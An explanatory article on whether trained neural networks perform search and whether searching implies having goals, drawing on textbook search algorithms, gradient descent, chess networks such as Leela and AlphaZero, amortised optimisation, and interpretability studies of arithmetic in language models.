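# Whether Learned AI Systems Are Search, and Whether Search Implies Goals

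## What search, learned models and goals are

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by considering options and choosing among them with a test or a score. A chess program searches when it works through moves and replies before it plays, and a route planner searches when it compares roads. For decades, search was a large part of what people meant by AI, and some writers still hold that all AI is search. Most of today's systems, however, are neural networks that engineers train on data, and nobody writes down the steps a network takes to reach an answer. It is therefore an open question whether these networks search or do something else with similar results. A further question is whether a system that searches thereby has goals. The answers to both depend on words that people use loosely, especially "search" and "goal".

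### The parts of a search

A problem usually comes with a way to recognise a solution but no method for producing one. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section 3.1, *Problem Solving as Search*) gives this as the reason search underlies so much of AI. A search program builds partial solutions, checks whether any of them solves the problem, and extends the ones that do not.

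*3.2 State Spaces* on artint.info lists the parts of a search problem. A state contains all the information needed to predict the effect of an action and to tell whether the goal holds. One state is the starting state. Each state has a set of available actions (called operators in older texts), and a function gives the new state that each action leads to. The goal is a test that returns true or false for any state. The problem may also include a measure of quality, such as the total cost of the actions. The search space is all the states that the actions can reach from the starting state.

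A problem in this form does not specify the rule for what to examine next, which textbooks call the search strategy. Two programs with the same problem but different strategies can differ enormously in how much work they do.

A general way to write down what a search is after is

x∗ = argmax f(x), over all x in X

X is the search space, x is any candidate in it, and f is the objective, a function that gives each candidate a number. "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest number, rather than the number itself, and x∗ is that candidate. In chess, X could be the legal moves and f the estimated chance of winning after each. A true-or-false goal test fits the formula if f is 1 for solutions and 0 for everything else, and a quantity to be minimized fits if f is that quantity with a minus sign in front.

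The formula defines the best answer but doesn't specify how to find it. A table of memorised answers could return x∗ without comparing it to any other candidate. *Searching State Space*, a set of lecture notes from Temple University, gives sorting as a case where search is unnecessary, because a person has already designed an algorithm for that specific problem. Search is the procedure of considering candidates and choosing among them, so a good answer is weak evidence that any search took place.

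Definitions also differ on where a search has to happen. The textbook uses "search" to mean computation over an internal representation, as distinct from lifting cushions to look for one's keys. Middlesex University's *Goals and State Space* counts both planning and actually moving about as ways to search. The difference hardly matters for a chess program, but it matters more for systems that can try something, look at the result and try again.

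### One route, found three ways

In a city where eleven streets cross eleven avenues, a driver at the central crossing wants to reach the crossing three blocks east and two blocks north. The states are the 121 crossings, the actions are moving one block north, east, south or west, and each block adds 1 to a route's length. The shortest routes are five blocks long, and there are ten of them, one for each way of ordering three moves east and two moves north.

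Breadth-first search examines crossings in order of their distance from the start. There is 1 crossing at distance zero, then 4, 8, 12 and 16 at distances one to four, for a total of 41, and none is the destination. Twenty more lie at distance five, and the program examines those until it reaches the destination. It therefore examines between 42 and 61 crossings in all, depending on how it orders crossings at equal distance. (This assumes that it remembers which crossings it has seen. Otherwise it can meet the same crossing again by every route that leads there, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the grid.) The method always finds a shortest route, but artint.info's *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies* notes that such algorithms "ignore where they are going until they find a goal".

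A heuristic is a rule that gives a good answer from features of the present situation without examining consequences. In route search it is an estimate of the distance left to go. A natural choice here is the Manhattan distance, which artint.info defines as the distance in the x-direction plus the distance in the y-direction. The algorithm A∗ (read "A star") adds the distance travelled so far to this estimate and always examines the crossing with the lowest sum next. At the start the sum is 0 + 5 = 5. One block east it is 1 + 4 = 5, and one block west it is 1 + 6 = 7. The twelve crossings in the rectangle between start and destination all have a sum of 5, and every crossing outside has at least 7, so A∗ never leaves the rectangle. It examines six crossings if it breaks ties in favour of the smallest remaining distance, and all twelve if it takes the oldest first. artint.info's *3.6 Informed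 (Heuristic) Search* warns that tie-breaking can matter this much. It also proves that A∗ still returns a shortest route, provided that the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

Now suppose an engineer has trained a neural network on many thousands of solved routes in this city. The network takes the current crossing and the destination as input and outputs a direction. A rule of this kind, from situation to action, is called a policy. At the start, the network outputs "east". The car drives one block, the network runs again, and after five runs the car has arrived. During the drive, no program lays out a route, compares routes or examines crossings ahead of the car, because the network learned which directions to give in training.

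All three methods can produce the same five turns, so a passenger could not tell which one was in use. Roadworks might reveal the difference. If the closed street were removed from its map, A∗ would examine more crossings and find the shortest route still open. The policy would drive the car up to the barrier if its input contained nothing about closures.

### Training and running a neural network

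A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It runs in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program usually called Leela, contains a network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Before training, the weights are random, so the output is effectively random too.

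Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, the system on which Leela is modelled. Older engines scored positions by features that people had picked by hand, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero started from the rules alone and played against itself. Its network takes a board position and gives two outputs: a list of move probabilities, p, and a forecast of the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training needs a number for how wrong these outputs are. This number is the loss:

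l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game. If the forecast was 0.4 and the game ended in a win, the first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. In the second term, π is the move probabilities that AlphaZero's tree search produced for the same position, and the term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach them. The third term discourages large weights, with θ standing for all the weights together and c for a constant.

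Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with fresh examples. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 such steps, with 4,096 positions in each. After training, the weights stay fixed and nothing computes the loss. One run of the finished network from input to output is called a single pass.

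A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates outcomes. In AlphaZero and Leela, a single network does both through two outputs. The policy output plays respectable chess by itself. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had Leela's policy output play on the chess site Lichess without a search program, and it reached a rating of 2237 in rapid games.

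A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a page of writing takes hundreds of passes. Many models now write intermediate text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. Each pass takes in what earlier passes produced, so this text can serve as scratch paper. An agent with tools is a language model inside a program that carries out some of the model's outputs, for instance by running code or opening a web page, and feeds the results back in as text.

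### Four places where search can occur

The claim that "the AI searches" could mean that search happens in training, inside a single pass, in written reasoning or in an outer program. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess system from Google DeepMind that could involve search in all four places. Its language model has 2.7 billion weights and was trained only on games in text form. Given a position, the model writes out legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and then the move it chooses.

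In training, the candidates are settings of the 2.7 billion weights and the score is the loss. This is search in a loose sense, because gradient descent holds one setting at a time and works out only which small change would improve it. Still, there is a space, a score and a rule for where to go next. Training also drew on ordinary search, because the model learned to reproduce win estimates from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that uses search. Leela likewise learned to match its policy output to the results of a tree search. None of this shows that either network searches when it plays, because a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search without learning to search.

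Search inside a single pass would have to happen in the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer sends to the next. Nobody programmed such a search into these models, so researchers have to look for it. The DeepMind model is poorly suited to this because even in its plainest mode it writes out its move values over many passes. Leela's policy network is better suited, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it with the outer search removed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested whether the network represents future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. They report that in certain positions the network looks ahead, meaning that it uses representations of future moves to choose the present one. This falls short of search, which also compares alternatives.

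Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their model to write out a search tree as text. The model lists the best few moves, writes down the position after each, evaluates the replies and carries the values back to the top of the tree. In one position it first favoured a move to d6, but after following three candidate moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It wrote a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions from existing games. They call this "internal search" because no outside controller takes part, but the candidates are visible in the text, and a single call to the model involves many passes through the network.

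The outer program in the same study was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have scored well so far and that it has not visited often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into the score of every move that led there. After the simulations, it typically plays the move with the most visits.

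The model rated 1367 without tree search, 1435 with 100 simulations per move, and 1707 with 2,000, on an Elo scale that covers only the programs in the study's own chess tournament. By the usual Elo formula, the 340-point lead of the 2,000-simulation version over the one without search means an expected score of about 88% against it. The weights were identical in each case, so the gain came from the outer search.

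Every practical search, in turn, needs some way to choose what to skip. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess states at 10⁴⁷. At the 70 million positions a second that Silver and colleagues report, Stockfish would need more than 10³¹ years to visit them all. AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand positions a second, yet it did not lose a game in its 100-game match against Stockfish. Its makers credit this to its network, which concentrated the search on the most promising lines.

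The same arrangement works outside games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which looks for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. The candidates are proofs, and the goal test is whether Lean accepts them. This test is much more reliable than a value network's estimate of who is winning in the middle of a chess game.

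### Three senses of "goal"

Textbooks use the phrase "has a goal" to describe a searching agent, but in ordinary speech the phrase means much more. Three familiar cases show the difference.

An assigned objective is one supplied by someone outside the system, such as the address a driver types into a satnav. The satnav looks for a route that scores well on that objective. If the driver types a different address, it plans a route there instead, and if she cancels the trip, it plans nothing. Trained models can receive assigned objectives in other ways, such as through a training signal or a sentence in a prompt.

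A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about across changed circumstances, whatever happens inside the system. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the heating longer when someone opens a window and less when the sun comes out. It only compares two temperatures and flips a switch, without considering any candidates, so a behavioural goal does not require search. An observer can test for a behavioural goal from outside by changing the circumstances and checking whether the system still brings about the outcome.

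An independent goal is one that a system pursues across tasks and contexts without being given it for the task at hand. For example, a woman who wants to stay close to her sister visits her, phones when the trains are on strike, and turns down a job abroad. Nobody gives her this aim at the start of each task, and it affects decisions that are ostensibly about something else. An independent goal can still have an outside cause, since her upbringing presumably had a lot to do with hers, and training might conceivably do the same for a network.

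The senses can overlap. A thermostat's target of 20 degrees is also an assigned objective, because somebody set the dial. A system can also have a goal in one sense but not another. When a driver ignores her satnav, the device still has the address but has no effect on where she goes.

The goal test of textbook search is a goal only in the assigned sense. In artint.info's depth-first search procedure, the goal is a function that returns true or false, and it is one of three inputs, along with the map and the path so far. A programmer who passes in a different function gets a search for something else from the same code. The procedure returns a path, which somebody may or may not follow, so by itself it does not reliably bring about any outcome in the world. artint.info's *Chapter 3 Searching for Solutions* treats replaceable goals as a mark of intelligence, arguing that an agent with fixed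 goals could not adapt when its goals change. A learned model could be different. Alignment researchers call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. No programmer passed that objective in, so replacing it would take more than changing an input.

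## The view that all AI is search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave this view its classic form in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. Their "heuristic search hypothesis" is that symbol-manipulating systems solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. They generalised this from twenty years of building programs and said they had no proof of it.

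The argument starts from the difference between recognising a solution and producing one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, and a program that lists legal moves is easy to write. But nobody has a program that lists only winning moves, so a chess program has to try moves and evaluate them with approximate measures.

Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had already built a program on these lines in 1957, the General Problem Solver. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference and picks an action that reduces it. For the equation 7X + 4 = 3X + 12, the goal is an expression of the form "X = a number". The solver subtracts the unwanted 3X on the right from both sides to get 4X + 4 = 12, then removes the unwanted 4 on the left to get 4X = 8, and divides by 4 to get X = 2. Newell and Simon counted this kind of algebra as search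 too, with a tree that has only one branch at each step. This is a very broad use of the word, since the solver never has to choose between two routes.

Newell and Simon did not think that more search meant more intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed the difference to knowledge, since a master recognises about 50,000 patterns that suggest moves directly. A system that knows enough goes straight to its goal, and searches only when its knowledge runs out. The hypothesis therefore allows for expert intuition, although it is less informative about systems that rely more on intuition.

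### Learning as search

The programs that Newell and Simon described mostly ran on rules that people had written. Mitchell's "An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem" (1979) extended the idea to programs that learn from examples, and his "Generalization as Search" (1982) developed it further. The candidates are hypotheses, which are general descriptions that might fit the examples, and the program tests whether they do.

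Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms a forager picks. It knows each mushroom's colour (red or brown), size (large or small) and location (wood or field). For each feature, a hypothesis either requires one value or accepts either, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. The forager picks a large brown mushroom in the wood, which is consistent with only eight of them. She leaves a large red one in the wood, which rules out the four that accept either colour. Then she picks a small brown one in the wood, and two hypotheses remain: "brown" and "brown and in the wood". Whether she picks a brown mushroom in a field would show which of the two is correct.

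The program can rule out hypotheses in groups instead of checking all 27 one by one. If a hypothesis includes a mushroom that the forager left, every more general hypothesis includes it too, so the program can discard them all. Mitchell's later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, presents this ordering as a way to organise the search efficiently. It also specifies that the space of hypotheses is predefined. If the forager picks anything "brown or small", the program can't find that rule because it is not among the 27.

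### Search, learning and computing power

The best-known recent text in this tradition is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. His first example is the chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive, deep search. Newell and Simon had thought brute-force chess unpromising, though they knew of no theoretical reason against it. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go twenty years later, in speech recognition and in computer vision.

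Sutton's essay gives less support to the claim that all AI is search than it may seem to. He names two methods that scale, search and learning. He calls learning "like search" because both can use huge amounts of computation, but two methods can share that property and still work quite differently. He also credits the advances in speech and vision to statistical methods and deep learning. His essay implies that all AI is search only if the reader adds Mitchell's premise that learning is itself a search.

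### What the description explains

A tree with B options at each step has Bᴰ paths of length D. AI researchers call this exponential growth the combinatorial explosion, and it is why heuristics matter so much in search. With ten options at each step, a computer that can examine a million paths can search six steps ahead, and one a thousand times faster can search only nine. But if a heuristic cuts the ten options to the three best, the original computer can search twelve steps ahead, because 3¹² is about 531,000.

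The same arithmetic explains why more computation helps, but only slowly. Each further step takes ten times as much computation as the last. Sutton's argument depends on the cost of computation falling exponentially. If it does, search can progress steadily even though the tree grows exponentially, because every tenfold increase in computing power allows one more step.

Describing AI as search also shows similarities between processes that otherwise look unrelated. Planning is a search for a good sequence of actions, inference is a search for the best interpretation of evidence, such as the words in a noisy recording, and learning is a search for a hypothesis that fits. Evolution can be seen as a search through possible organisms, with reproduction as the score. In each case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Each process also makes considerable progress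 by slightly changing a fairly good candidate, as when evolution makes a limb a little longer. Engineers have used these similarities in genetic algorithms, which solve design problems by mutating and selecting candidate solutions.

Describing AI as search is less helpful when nobody can write down a test for a good solution. The space of all thousand-word essays is easy to define, but a program can't search it for a good one without some way to tell good essays from bad.

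### Training as search over weights

Neural networks fit the view most easily during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights and improve them by some objective. For a single weight w, gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

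L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², w starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The rate of change is −6, so w moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69.

A program could set a single weight by trying many values, but Leela's network has about 109 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have roughly 33 million digits. Gradient descent is feasible because it calculates the slope for every weight at once instead of trying combinations, and the computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of weights.

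Gradient descent differs from textbook search in two ways. A∗ keeps a list of crossings it has yet to examine and can return to one when a promising street leads nowhere, but gradient descent usually keeps no such list, so it can't go back. Gradient descent also has no goal test. A route planner stops when it reaches the destination, but the training program can't determine from a low loss whether a lower one exists, so engineers stop training when the budget runs out or progress stalls.

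Even if training counts as search, the training program performs it, not the network being trained. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a learning algorithm can search for a network that does not itself search.

### The triviality objection

A defender of the view could argue that the trained network also searches. Leela's policy output plays good chess without an outer search program, but it still selects one move from all the legal ones. The AI researcher François Chollet has described models that reason in text as searching over programs. But if any selection of an output counts as search, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the view.

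Any program can be described as a search. For a given input, let y be the program's output and X the set of all possible outputs. Define the objective f so that f(y) = 1 and f(x) = 0 for every other x in X. The program's output is then the argmax of f over X. In this sense, a pocket calculator that adds 2 and 3 searches the whole numbers and finds 5, the one with the highest score. Because this description fits every program, we learn nothing about a particular program from it.

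Hubinger and colleagues construct the same kind of objective for a bottle cap, which equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. They point out that knowing this objective is useless. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which uses it to show why a system's internals matter as well as its behaviour. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching.

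Philosophers have had a similar argument about computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a "simple mapping account", on which a physical system performs a computation if its changes of state can be matched to the steps of that computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such matches are too easy to find. For example, a rock warming in the sun might pass through four temperatures, each one degree above the last. If we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock matches a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output is wired back to its input. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* gives a more extreme example, in which a piece of the Berlin Wall counts as running Microsoft Word.

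One reply is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. A working NOT gate would turn a 0 into a 1 whenever it received one. A rock at the first temperature might warm up or cool down, depending on the time of day, so the match that morning was a coincidence. David Chalmers likewise argues in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* that a proper account of implementation strongly constrains which systems implement which computations.

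In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) distinguishes the claim that the universe is a computer from the claim that it can be described as one, since the two are often confused. He rejects both as theories but thinks the idea can be useful as a metaphor. "All AI is search" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that every AI system can be described as search, which is true, but equally true of a calculator. If it means that every AI system works by search, it is a substantial claim that could be false.

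### Five tests for search

To give the substantial claim some content, we need questions that a system can fail. The following five do for search roughly what the question about other circumstances does for the rock:

1. **Are several candidates represented?** Something in the system has to stand for options besides the one it finally produces.
2. **Are they scored?** The system has to compute how good the options are, at least relative to one another.
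3. **Does the choice depend on the scores?** If an experimenter raised the score of a rejected option far enough, the system should choose that option.
4. **Does more computation improve the result?** A system that can examine more candidates should tend to find better ones, until it has exhausted the space.
5. **Does changing the objective redirect the result?** The same machinery, given a different score, should find something that does well by the new score.

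Search is defined as scoring candidates and making a choice that depends on the scores. The questions about computation and objectives are about effects that search usually has, which an experimenter can often check without looking inside the system. Alone, these effects are weaker evidence of search. For example, a program that calculates π gets more digits right the longer it runs, but it doesn't consider any candidates.

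| System | Several candidates | Scored | Choice depends on scores | More computation helps | New objective redirects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | No | No | No | No | Only to another sort order |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image classifier | Yes, a fixed list of labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient descent | Usually one at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a point | Yes |

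Merge sort, a standard sorting routine, splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front items comes first. Ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders, but merge sort needs at most 25 comparisons between names and never compares one complete order with another. Extra time after it finishes doesn't improve the result. A programmer can make it sort by age instead of by name, but can't use it to seat ten guests so that no enemies sit together. Some sorting routines are harder to classify. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so each swap improves the list slightly, much as a step of gradient descent improves a network.

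A conventional chess engine passes every test. It compares moves by their consequences, and it usually plays better with more time. If a programmer changes the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins, and reverses the engine's scoring to match, the same search code will look for ways to get checkmated. AlphaZero would be harder to redirect. Its tree search would still work, but the network that proposes moves and predicts results would need retraining, because it learned from games in which both sides were trying to checkmate each other.

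The image classifier is the most instructive case because it appears to pass the tests in the definition. It scores every label on its list, and a final line of code picks the highest. This is search in a very thin sense. The hard part is computing good scores from the pixels, and the final comparison doesn't show how the network does that. The network makes one pass of fixed length, so it can't use extra time. The loss function used to train it is no longer there to change, so an engineer who wanted it to judge photographs by artistic merit would have to retrain it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, in general, such classifiers are produced by optimization but do not themselves optimize. A language model's list of next-token probabilities also doesn't show whether the model searched for them.

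Gradient descent, which produced the classifier, does much better on the same tests. More steps usually lower the loss until progress levels off, and a different loss produces a different network. Gradient descent's one weakness is that it holds a single candidate at a time. So the view is roughly right about how engineers train neural networks, but that does not mean the networks search when they run.

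## The view that trained models mostly replace search

If training is a search through possible weights, the finished network may not need to search. On this view, training uses a lot of computation to find good answers, and the trained model then produces similar answers directly. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher then at the company Conjecture, distinguished searching for answers from producing them directly in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that almost all contemporary machine learning produces answers directly. He also expects future general-purpose systems to be hybrids that mostly do the same and search only some of the time, though he says he is highly uncertain about that.

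### Direct and amortised optimisation

A direct optimiser works out its answer when a situation arises. In situation s, it looks for the action a with the highest score:

a∗(s) = argmax f(a, s), over all actions a

Tree search in chess does this approximately, building a new tree for every move. An amortised optimiser instead learns from many situations for which somebody already has good answers. Training adjusts the weights θ until the network's output, π_θ(s), is close to those answers:

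θ∗ = argmin E[L(a∗(s), π_θ(s))], over all weights θ

L is the loss, E is the average over the training situations, and "argmin" means the weights that make this average lowest. At run time, the system computes π_θ∗(s) and stops. (Millidge wrote his own formulas for estimating statistical parameters. A commenter found them confusing and proposed a plainer version, close to this one.)

The idea predates the essay. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes it as using learning to predict the solutions to recurring, similar problems. The training data need not contain solutions. In *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), for example, the training program scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the average score. Some reinforcement learning is similar in that the reward changes the weights during training, but the trained policy does not use it.

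The main attraction is saving computation. If training takes C units of computation, one search takes c and one pass through the network takes p, amortisation saves computation overall after C / (c − p) uses. Suppose training takes as much computation as a million searches, and a pass takes a hundredth as much as a search. The network then saves computation overall after about 1.01 million uses, and each later answer takes 99% less computation than a search. Amos reports that amortised methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than traditional ones.

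The disadvantage appears in new situations. A direct optimiser needs only a list of possible actions and a way to score them. In Millidge's example, a tree-search program given only the rules of chess plays arbitrarily well if it has enough computing power, whereas an amortised player has to be trained on millions of games. In an unfamiliar position, the amortised player depends on how well its network generalises from those games. Millidge infers that more computation can take a direct optimiser arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised one will tend to stay close to its training data. A commenter replied that if developers use the extra computation to generate more experience, the data may come to include the same surprising solutions that a direct optimiser would have found.

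An engineer can also change a direct optimiser's objective by replacing the score f. An amortised optimiser, like the image classifier, no longer contains the score that shaped it, so it can respond to a new objective only if the objective is one of its inputs and training covered enough variety. For example, the network that learned to give driving directions can handle a new destination, but it can't switch to the most scenic route if all its training routes were the shortest ones.

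### Chess without a search program

Chess is a hard test for amortisation because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network could learn. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move values for about 530 million positions, and would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. In that time, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, so the network saves computation overall only if it plays a great deal.

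The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move, and outputs probabilities for 128 bands of winning chances. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. The program doesn't look at the opponent's replies. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

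Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. They suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost positions that programs play on, because ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling networks of this kind "grandmaster" because nobody has tested one at classical time controls. Apart from online blitz, they found only one record of play against a human. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's policy network won five games against a player rated above 2100.

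The program also used Stockfish to help finish winning games. The network's training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so in a winning position the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluations agreed, played Stockfish's top move. This affected only games that were already almost won, but it means the 2895 rating was achieved with some help from search.

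Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with 400 games for each pair:

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | Scores each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
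| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network alone | Single pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | Scores each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | Single pass | 1777 | 56.1% |

The network finished 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether closing this gap would take a larger network or a different design.

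The Leela rows are more informative about search because they compare the same network with and without it. Adding 400 simulations to the policy network raised its rating by 566 points, enough for an expected score of about 96% against the version without them. A network that already chose the best move in every position would gain nothing from search, so the 566 points roughly measure what the network had not learned in training. They don't show that amortisation has a fixed limit, since search would add less to a better network.

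Networks have improved since. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed one around the geometry of the board. It reached a rating of 2347 in a single pass, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network on the same scale, and used about a thirtieth of that network's computation per move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, raised the rating to 2374 in a single pass and 2466 when the program scored each legal move. AlphaZero's rating with 400 simulations in the 2024 tournament was also about 2466, although ratings from separate tournaments are only roughly comparable. *CHSM8* (2026) uses another scale, on which the DeepMind network is rated 2505 and a related DeepMind network with 136 million parameters is rated higher, at 2584.

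These newer networks still learned from search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained theirs on games in which an earlier Leela network had examined 600 positions per move. Miłosz and colleagues then took a released Leela network of the same design and trained it further through self-play without any tree search. The best version gained about 17 points of playing strength, with a margin of error of 8. A version they trained only on puzzles solved the most puzzles but lost 258 points, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for game results.

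Search at run time still makes trained chess programs stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the rating of an engine built with limited computing power rose from 1,658 with its policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. Even a narrow search helped a program in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), which kept only the three most promising lines. Its rating rose from 2,115 to 2,593 when it searched six moves deep instead of two. The chess evidence therefore supports "mostly replace" better than "replace", because a trained network can match a fairly strong search program, but the strongest programs combine a trained network with search.

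### Many heuristics instead of one algorithm

Ratings measure how well a network plays, but not how it arrives at its moves. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of four language models as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =", to find out whether they had learned a general method, such as column subtraction, or had memorised the answers. It concluded that the models combine many heuristics rather than doing either.

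To find the parts of a model that matter, they ran it on one calculation while replacing the activations of a single component with those from another calculation. If the answer changed, the component was important. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, the components they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. Within the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good results. (A neuron here is a single number in a layer's calculation.)

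Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results between 140 and 160, and a third for results ending in 8. Each neuron also makes many wrong answers more likely, but 158 is the only number that all three make more likely.

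Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic of this sort. They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On calculations to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other calculations. The remaining accuracy makes sense if each answer depends on several heuristics. This explanation also covers the models' mistakes, where enough heuristics applied but on average gave the correct number slightly less support.

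The study has several limits. The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the neurons. The models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read digits separately might work differently. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

The study also did not test whether a network searches, because column subtraction is not a search. It does show how a network can produce precise answers from many rough rules. A chess network might estimate the value of a move in the same way, but showing this would require evidence from chess networks.

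### Models as simulators

A trained model may learn to produce the same kinds of output as the process that generated its training examples. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus applied this idea to language models in the essay "Simulators". Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* explains the idea by contrasting it with three older pictures of advanced AI: an agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT is none of these. It learned to predict text, so it can continue a story about any of them, depending on what the prompt makes likely. Any goals belong to the character in the text, and a different prompt can produce a character with different goals.

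Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained two chess networks with the same basic design. One learned from moves that Leela had chosen by tree search, and it plays very well. The other, Maia-3, learned from blitz games between people, with the players' ratings as an input, and it predicts what players of a given strength will do, including their mistakes. It matches the human move 57.1% of the time. Allie, an earlier model for the same task, matched 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. Search adds hundreds of rating points when the aim is to win, but it hardly helped Allie predict the moves of people playing quickly.

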